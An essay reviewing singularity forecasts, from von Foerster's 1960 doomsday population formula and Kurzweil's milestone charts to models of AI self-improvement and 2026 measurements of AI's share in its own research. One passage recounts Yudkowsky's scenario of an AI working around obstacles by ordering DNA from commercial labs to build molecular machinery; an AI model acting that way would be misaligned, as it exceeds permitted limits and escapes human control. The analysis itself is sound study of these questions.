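Kurzweil extends curves that fit the past to put dates on events that Vinge thought nobody could foresee. A good fit describes the years it covers, but extending the curve requires some reason to think that whatever caused the growth will go on causing it. Even a curve that fits well can fail badly, as did a 1960 formula for world population that predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

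### The population formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth and produces an S-curve, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The physicist Heinz von Foerster suspected that people are different because they communicate. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that communicating creatures can form coalitions until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. More people would make a stronger coalition, so the growth rate per person would rise with the population. If that rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = aN², and the solution is hyperbolic.

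They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. At t = 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, the formula divides by zero. The margin of error on that date was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was partly a joke. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the problem.

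| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% a year |

On 13 November 2026, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea wrote in *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) that the population would have tended to infinity if it had kept growing at its 1960 rate. This is a natural mistake, but at a constant 1.5% a year, three billion people in 1960 become about eight billion by November 2026, roughly the actual population. The formula reached infinity only because its growth rate kept rising.

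The formula's main assumption failed almost at once, when the growth rate stopped rising. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. But the total population took much longer to fall behind the formula, because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required, so the formula seemed to be passing its test for another three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, an American cybernetics scholar, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) adds that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

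The population had grown because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Parents then chose to have fewer children. Nobody could have learned this from the fit, because the formula combines births and deaths into a single growth rate, and the 24 estimates came almost entirely from centuries of high birth rates. Basic demography would have helped more than another estimate. Even if nobody dies, a population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, and hardly any country has had more than about five births a year for every hundred people. The formula requires growth above 5% from 2007 onwards, so it had to fail about twenty years before doomsday, whatever parents chose.

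The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100, with a different exponent, also matches the data reasonably well, so the fit did not settle the date. Von Foerster and his co-authors had drawn confidence from how the date became more exact over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. But this precision depended on the formula being right. Run backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

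They proposed roughly halving the birth rate, which is now slightly below half its 1960 level. According to a social media post reprinted in Ta Nea, the paper helped make its own prediction false. That is generous, since most of the parents had never heard of it. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, thinks people had fewer children mainly because rising living standards gave them other things they preferred to do.

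In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Alexander Chislenko warned that the population formula was no more a law than Moore's observation about chips, because projecting a trend without analysing its mechanism is only a mental exercise. He and his son had calculated how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko also noticed that forecasters had moved from population to energy use, then space travel, then computers, as each trend slowed. He suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. If so, the curves that look most impressive at any moment are a biased sample.

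### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

The same bias affects Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic axes, the points form a nearly straight line, whose slope means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age. Any list with about as many events from 1,000 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 10 years ago will produce such a line. For example, events from 1,000, 300, 100, 30, 10 and 3 years ago are separated by gaps of 700, 200, 70, 20 and 7 years. Each gap is about two-thirds of the age of the event before it, so the points fall almost perfectly on a line.

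People tend to remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A monk in 1500 might have listed the Creation, the birth of Christ, the founding of his abbey, a war in his grandfather's time and last year's harvest. His list would also have shown history accelerating towards a climax in his own time.

The axes make the points look even closer to a straight line. Every event on a list has already happened, so the gap between one event and the next cannot be longer than the time since the earlier event, and no point can lie above the diagonal. The chart also covers so many powers of ten that a threefold error moves a point by only about half a division.

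At least some of the acceleration is real. Early humans made much the same kind of hand axe for more than a million years, while tools since the steam engine have changed far faster. But the selection of events exaggerates the acceleration by an unknown amount, so the slope of the line does not measure how quickly change has accelerated.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly criticized the chart, citing the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended its line to the present. On Kurzweil's chart, the gap before the next event is about half the time since the last one. An event from a year ago should therefore lead to another within six months, and one from yesterday within twelve hours. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called this extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can be extended only if time is on a linear axis, and only after checking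 that some technology will be available to sustain the growth. In his view, the milestone charts show only that there has been acceleration. He was right about the mathematics, but that means the charts don't support 2045 or any other date.

### Modis, the S-curve and the missing milestones

Much of Kurzweil's milestone data came from Theodore Modis, who was unhappy with how Kurzweil used it. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review for a forecasting journal, Modis (2006) wrote that he had collected fourteen lists of events and had warned readers that two were not independent. One had come without dates, so he had added them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Another list came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. Kurzweil then counted the average of thirteen of the lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

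Modis also objected to the statistics. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient beside his exponential fits, but a high correlation does not show that an exponential fits better than some other curve. An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential in its early stages. Modis believes that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so he thinks every exponential trend is the first part of an S-curve.

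To test this on the milestones, he had sorted 302 events into 28 clusters. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, the change each one brings is proportional to 1 divided by the gap after it, so milestones that come closer together bring more change. An exponential and a bell-shaped curve, which is the rate of growth along an S-curve, fitted the results about equally well. But they gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

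| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

By 2022 the exponential implied a new milestone every six days. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that all five dates in the middle column had passed without an event on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy. This is good evidence against extending the milestone series exponentially, although Kurzweil had already disowned that extension.

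A year later, Modis changed his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists AI as a milestone of 2023, comparable to the internet. The exponential had predicted a milestone fourteen years earlier, and the S-curve had predicted one ten years later, in 2033, for which he had suggested AI as a candidate. His new curve puts the next milestone at around 2050 to 2052. His revised data include 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. The revision shows how much the result depends on one person's view of what counts as a milestone, though there is nothing dishonest about it.

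Modis's S-curves have not been reliable forecasts either. In his 2012 chapter, he expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans and, for the time being, at 33% of people outside the United States and Europe. By 2025, about three-quarters of the world's people were online. He also used American oil production as a model S-curve past its midpoint, which implies falling annual output, but fracking then raised output to record levels.

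Modis's two fits for world population gave ceilings that differ by a factor of nearly 200. Using data from the twentieth century, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he fitted the same type of curve to data going back to the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He is surely right that growth in a finite world levels off eventually, but before a curve has visibly begun to bend, the data are of very little use for predicting where it will stop.

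Other researchers have fitted a hyperbola to the milestones. *The Singularity in Big History* reports that a very simple formula, similar to von Foerster's equation, describes Kurzweil's series almost perfectly and reaches infinity around 2029. But it finds no reason to expect the acceleration to continue until then.

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's law in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT's *Technology Review*. They wrote that laws of this kind "work until they don't", because they describe past progress and are not physical laws. Kurzweil replied in the magazine a week later that Allen and Greaves were confusing a single paradigm, which does stop working, with the whole series of paradigms.

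Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but physicists can predict the pressure of the whole gas, and he thinks the combined progress of thousands of competing inventors is predictable in the same way. But physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules, and from the derivation they can work out when the laws fail, for instance at very high pressure. Kurzweil has no comparable derivation for working out when successors to the transistor would stop arriving.

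Allen and Greaves's second point was that faster hardware does not supply the software for a mind. They thought this software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. Kurzweil replied with the example of a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, some 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware. But researchers already knew exactly what a correct answer to that problem looked like, which made progress on it much easier than progress on a theory of the mind.

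They called their main argument the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, each further step becomes harder because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They expected the brain to be an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its circuits for a particular purpose, whereas a computer's memory repeats the same part billions of times. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify a hundred trillion connections individually, so the brain's design must be highly repetitive. He added that engineers can build a device to regulate blood sugar without simulating every cell of the pancreas.

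The reply is effective against the claim that every circuit has its own design, but much weaker against the brake itself, which concerns how fast people make discoveries. Economists have found that many fields need ever more researchers to keep making progress at the same pace.

The last dispute was about AI. Allen and Greaves called existing programs narrow and brittle, unlike people, who can infer, for example, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Kurzweil pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year after taking in 200 million pages of text. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the article, one reader suspected that by the time an AI could draw the tightrope inference, human-level AI would not be far off.

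Today's language models draw that inference easily, and their builders did not need the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought essential. Kurzweil has done better than his critics on this point, though he too expected the software to come from studying the brain. Allen and Greaves's closing prediction, that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near, now looks much less safe than it did in 2011.

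### How well technology trends have held up

Kurzweil has a stronger case when he keeps to computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled his own record of computer performance, starting with calculation by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. This confirms that the trend has outlasted several changes of technology. However, Nordhaus found that progress became much faster after a sharp break around the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil sees a curve that steepens throughout.

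In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues found some support for Kurzweil's version. They examined six long series on storing, sending and processing information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six, and the data were consistent with shrinking doubling times. This led them to ask whether the trends could last. However, a series that grows slowly before 1940 and quickly afterwards will also fail a test for a constant doubling time. Only Kurzweil's version requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and his own figures since 2005 show it getting longer.

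The best test of trend extrapolation is *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), in which Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each technology, they fitted several rules to the data up to some past year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft production.

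Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. This is evidence for Kurzweil, because a simple rule can forecast the cost of a technology better than many sceptics would expect. But the forecasts became steadily less accurate the further ahead they reached, and most series covered only a few decades, so the results are weak evidence about an extrapolation to 2045.

The two rules did almost equally well because production in these industries also tended to grow exponentially. Their predictions differ when that growth slows. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years and cost falls by about 7% a year. If growth drops to 5%, a doubling takes fourteen years and cost falls by less than 2% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. If Wright is right, progress depends on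 how much people build and buy rather than on the passage of time, and it will slow when they stop buying more.

### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

Computing could stay cheap for decades without transforming the economy, so Nordhaus asked what the statistics should look like if cheap computing were about to transform it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal article 2021), he treated the singularity as a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth.

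His argument depends on how easily people and firms can replace other things with information. If the price of computing halves and buyers respond by using 2.8 times as much, their total spending on it rises by about 40%. Computing then takes up a growing share of the economy, so its rapid progress adds more to overall growth each year, and growth speeds up. If buyers use only 1.4 times as much, their spending falls by about 30%. Computing then becomes a cheap and shrinking part of the economy, and growth depends on whatever is still hard to improve.

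Nordhaus derived seven tests from this theory and applied them mostly to American data. The data met two of the seven. Capital's share of national income, for example, had been rising, as it should if machines are replacing workers. But productivity growth, which should have been accelerating, had slowed. Even the trends in the predicted direction were so gradual that he estimated they would take about a century or more to produce a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near.

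These tests are valuable because Nordhaus chose them on the basis of a theory, and an advocate could say in advance which results would support his case. But they can miss a change that has only just begun. His data stop before the spread of language models and the enormous recent spending on data centres. Von Foerster's formula shows that a total can seem to be growing well for decades after its growth rate has started to fall. Similarly, a new technology might already be raising the growth rate of some industries without yet making much difference to national income.

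### The AI trend lines of 2025 and 2026

Newer curves measure AI more directly, and one of them tracks prices. In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared what companies charged per token, the small unit of text that language models process. The price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. A range that wide hardly amounts to one trend. Price per token can also mislead, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

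The cost of a finished task avoids that problem. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, estimated that in December 2024 a model scored 88% on its first puzzle set at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later another model scored slightly higher at $11.64 per puzzle, and in 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52. The cost fell far faster than Moore's law would suggest, and most of the drop must have come from better software and training, since chips do not improve several hundredfold in a year. But once a model solves nearly every puzzle, further price drops show only that an existing ability is getting cheaper.

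Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after individual tests become too easy. The best score went from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year, and it has stayed close to that pace since. This looks like a single change of speed, and there is no sign so far of the continuous acceleration in Kurzweil's equations. But Epoch chose the scale, and nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 is as large a step as going from 130 to 140. A straight line on this chart could therefore represent steady, exponential or slowing growth in whatever people care about.

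METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives different doubling times for different starting dates. The last column projects the horizon two years ahead at each rate, starting from five hours, roughly the horizon of the best model in METR's table.

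| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 240 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 1,500 hours |

The shortest window gives a horizon more than twenty times as long as the longest one. Recent data better reflect how companies now build their models, but they include fewer models, and an unusually good year has more influence on the result. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a much smaller effect than the choice of window has.

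Two months later, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Such a large rise within months fits the fastest of the three rates better than the slowest. But METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the result is not enough to tell the forecasts apart. To check the bottom row of the table, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person most of a working year, and people willing to do them.

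## What a causal model of runaway progress would need

A causal model explains what makes something grow, and so when it would stop, while a curve shows only how fast it has grown. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod a little further out of the pile, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing, although anyone extrapolating from the earlier pulls would have expected it to level off again. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

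Fermi could predict this because he knew how many new neutrons each neutron would produce on average. He had raised that average to 1.0006, so each generation was slightly larger than the last. He also knew that a small share of the neutrons emerge late. The reaction in this pile could not keep growing without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

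A causal model of runaway progress has to specify which inputs produce progress, and how strongly and after what delay progress adds to those inputs. It also has to include whatever would weaken this feedback loop, as the control rod did in the Chicago reactor.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil supplied

Vinge named intelligence as the main input and described how it feeds back, with superhuman minds creating still more intelligent ones. He also considered what could stop the process, chiefly a failure to organise ever larger software. But he never said how much one gain in intelligence would speed up the next. His analogy with the rise of humankind shows a faster process replacing a slower one, but not minds improving themselves, because human brains stayed much the same while human technology advanced.

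Kurzweil came closer with his first pair of equations, in which knowledge and computing power drive each other. They are a causal model, though a very simple one with nothing to slow the loop. The extra speed in his double exponential comes from outside the loop, because he assumed that spending on computers would rise exponentially regardless of what the computers could do.

### One equation with three outcomes

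Much of the dispute comes down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the ability of the machines that do research, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant k sets the starting speed, and p determines how strongly the present level of ability affects the rate of improvement. When A doubles, the rate rises 1.4 times if p is 0.5, twice if p is 1, and 2.8 times if p is 1.5. With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, the three cases develop like this:

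| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | no value |

The formulas for the columns are (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for p = 1.5. With p = 0.5, the machines keep improving forever, but the first doubling takes about eight years and the second about twelve. With p = 1, every doubling takes about seven years. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about six years and the second about four, and infinitely many doublings occur before year 20.

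Changing k changes only how long A takes to reach a given value. At k = 0.05, A still reaches 4, 7.4 and infinity in the three cases, but after forty years. Whether progress runs away depends on p, which neither Vinge nor Kurzweil measured. Kurzweil's first pair of equations assumes that p is 1.

Past growth is a poor guide to p. Setting p to 0.9, 1 or 1.1 gives 6.2, 7.4 or 9.3 after 20 years, and a forecaster who had to estimate k from the same data could easily confuse the three cases. After 90 years, they give about 600, 8,000 and 10 billion. Telling the cases apart early requires measuring how the loop works.

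A value of p above one today would mean acceleration only for a while, because p would fall as the machines neared some limit.

### The case for a strong loop

Good assumed that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In 2010 Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design another 10% more intelligent than itself, and about 48 such generations would multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

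Chalmers thought that 10% more intelligence would probably yield an even larger gain in the next generation. He argued from the example of Alan Turing, whose ability was relatively close to an average person's, but who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

A slightly weaker version of the thesis no longer implies an explosion. If each generation brings only nine-tenths of the previous improvement, so that a 10% gain is followed by gains of 9% and then 8.1%, intelligence will never exceed about 2.7 times its starting level, however many generations follow.

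The example of Turing cannot show which of these cases holds. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it samples a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, but the thesis could still be true.

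Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms, as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more. He described three possible results:

- **Fizzle.** On many problems, each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so the return grows only as the logarithm of the work. An AI that put in a million units of work would get back about 14, and reinvesting those would add about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.
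- **Combustion.** Clever people have been reinvesting their discoveries for decades, and the world economy has still grown only about exponentially. Machines would join that economy gradually and raise its growth rate, perhaps until it doubled within months.
- **Explosion.** An AI can reinvest in its own mind, which people never could, so its abilities would grow much faster than theirs.

Yudkowsky defended the third partly with evidence from human evolution. If better minds needed exponentially more natural selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He admitted that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also works differently from engineering, so its pace is weak evidence about how hard engineers would find the next improvement.

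For the same reason, Yudkowsky opposed forecasts that extend historical curves, as Kurzweil's do. People invented farming, science and computers with brains that they could not enlarge, speed up or rewire. A trend from those years describes progress without the self-improvement loop, and it may break once that loop exists, as the neutron trend did in Chicago. He therefore wanted forecasters to look for underlying causes instead of similar past events.

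His objection works against sceptics too, because steady growth so far does not show that growth will stay steady. It also gives a reason to expect faster progress, since a new feedback should add to whatever already drives progress. But it does not show that the feedback would add enough to push p above one.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have the full model. He quoted Anders Sandberg's 2010 complaint about "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and he treated the returns on reinvestment as an open problem. Forty-eight years after Good's paper, one of the idea's main advocates agreed with the critics that a step was missing. He proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which past observations would refute it. A claim in that form would pass the test Brooks later set for claims about distant AI.

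### Harder tasks and slow experiments

Hanson had identified the hidden assumption in 1998. He described an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and noticed that people who expect an explosion assume the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. The result changes completely if it does not:

| Each 1% step gets harder by | Time needed for each step | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1% less than the last | 2 |
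| 1% | always the same | 1 |
| 2% | about 1% more than the last | about 0 |

In the first row, if the first step takes a month, infinitely many steps fit into 101 months. In the last row, the engineer improves by roughly the same absolute amount every month.

Hanson expected the easy gains to come first. Teachers start with the most valuable ideas, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more slowly with time. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson explained that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

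Yudkowsky's argument about brains answers most of these examples, since students and factory workers cannot rebuild their own minds. The chip engineers are harder to dismiss, because faster chips helped them design later ones. But computers did only part of that work, so the feedback loop was weak and may be a poor guide to machines that do all of it.

Max More doubted the first step from human-level to superhuman machines. He pointed out that the world already contains billions of human-level minds, and that its cognitive scientists have not built a better one. Human-level machines would think faster, but human researchers can also speed up their work by dividing it among themselves. He thought extra speed would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. A fast mind would also have to wait for experiments and other people.

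Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how such delays limit overall speed. If thinking takes 90% of the time in a research project and experiments take 10%, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast. Thorstad applies the same rule to algorithms, whose slowest component limits how quickly the whole can run.

Yudkowsky answered that a heap of bricks will not push the cadmium rod back out, but an AI will look for ways around an obstacle. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that deliver within days, and builds molecular machinery from what they send. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the protein-folding problem in 2020, but no such machinery has followed. A better scientist may well need fewer experiments and can run many at once, but nobody knows how few would be enough.

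Thorstad makes the fullest case against the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that would follow. Most advocates expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so rapid growth would have to continue through a very long series of improvements. He thinks a claim this strong needs far better evidence than a few suggestive examples.

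He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better fisher is left with the wary ones. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty to less than one. He adds that chips are running into physical limits, since transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars.

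Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasting. This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. A gain of 400 chess rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

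He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. The following year, METR published one, its time horizon. But the computing power companies used for training was also growing exponentially, so METR's curve does not show that the machines were driving their own progress.

The best evidence for the fishing argument comes from Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping chips improving at about the same rate took roughly eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad treats this as a warning for anyone who expects machines to improve themselves quickly.

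Yet the same figure is compatible with runaway progress. An eighteenfold rise is just over four doublings of research effort, while 43 years of Moore's law are more than twenty doublings of the number of transistors. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output. Suppose that every doubling of output had also doubled the research effort, as it might if the chips themselves did the research. Effort would then have grown five times as fast as it needed to, and Moore's law would have sped up. In fact people did the research, and their number does not rise with the number of transistors, so Moore's law did not speed up. Falling research productivity prevents runaway progress only if research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

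### Three loops and a returns parameter

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), researchers turn this comparison into something measurable. They ask how many times output doubles when research input doubles, a number that can serve as a returns parameter, r. If r is above one, each doubling of output, once it feeds back as input, produces more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below one, progress slows down. When machines do all the research and their total effort rises in proportion to their output, the link with the earlier equation is

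p = 2 − 1/r

The three cases in the first table therefore correspond to returns of two-thirds, one and two.

Forethought applies the test to three loops. It measures output in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible growth before physical limits |
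|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research on algorithms, training data and ways of using models | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | a trillion times |
| Chip technology | research and design at chip companies | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | about 65% | a million times |
| Chip production | building and running the factories, with robots | years to build a factory | about 80% | 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

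Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration if the first two loops operate together, and 90% if all three do. It calls these estimates very rough. They exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, which are a large part of what More had in mind.

The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest because new factories take years to build. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, so better designs need to add only a little to bring the loop's returns above one. A runaway that depended on new factories would begin as what Vinge called a soft takeoff. The software loop could go much faster because it needs no construction, and AI companies can automate it with data from their own work.

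For software, Forethought relies on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research brings 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of output takes about 11% less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about nine years. At 3.6, they fit into about two and a half years. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow. Both sides can now express their disagreement as a number, but the range includes both outcomes, so nobody can yet say who is right.

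The past record may also exaggerate the returns on software research. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms for the largest models improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but those for small models by only 1.5. Some of the improvements evidently pay off only with more computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software research might achieve much less than it has while companies kept buying more.

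### The threshold and the 2026 estimate

In September 2026, a group of economists tried to work out whether AI's contribution to its own development is already strong enough to keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model progress in algorithms with the numbers of people and computers held fixed. Their condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration" is the same as p > 1. They break the loop into three links and multiply the strengths:

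1. **From research to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. **From algorithms to capabilities.** Tripling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index by about seven points.
3. **From capabilities to research.** A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.

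They therefore calculated that the third link would need a strength of about 15% per point. At that rate, seven points roughly triple the research effort, which triples efficiency again and closes the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model had not made engineers more productive. In an Anthropic survey, staff reported that more recent models had made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has probably been getting stronger, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

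| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 15% |

The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make their conclusion safer. But other inputs could reverse it. They cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the link could be stronger today. "Not yet" is a reasonable central guess, but the data are too poor to support a firmer conclusion.

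Their model also includes money, which Kurzweil had treated as an outside factor. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which improve the AI. This loop can accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Opposition can also interfere with it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition helped cancel at least twenty American data centre projects.

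### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published a different kind of figure, the share of its research that AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

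The increase in Claude's share of the work is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% of the work had taken 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half the time research takes. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

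The reported gains get smaller as the measures get closer to the quantity in the equation. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff in the survey put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Yet Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold speed-up of its overall progress. These figures come from different dates and methods, but the pattern fits Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company.

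OpenAI's use of computing also illustrates More's point about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the company's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models for release. If better ideas still need as many trial runs, the supply of chips will limit how fast even cleverer researchers can make progress.

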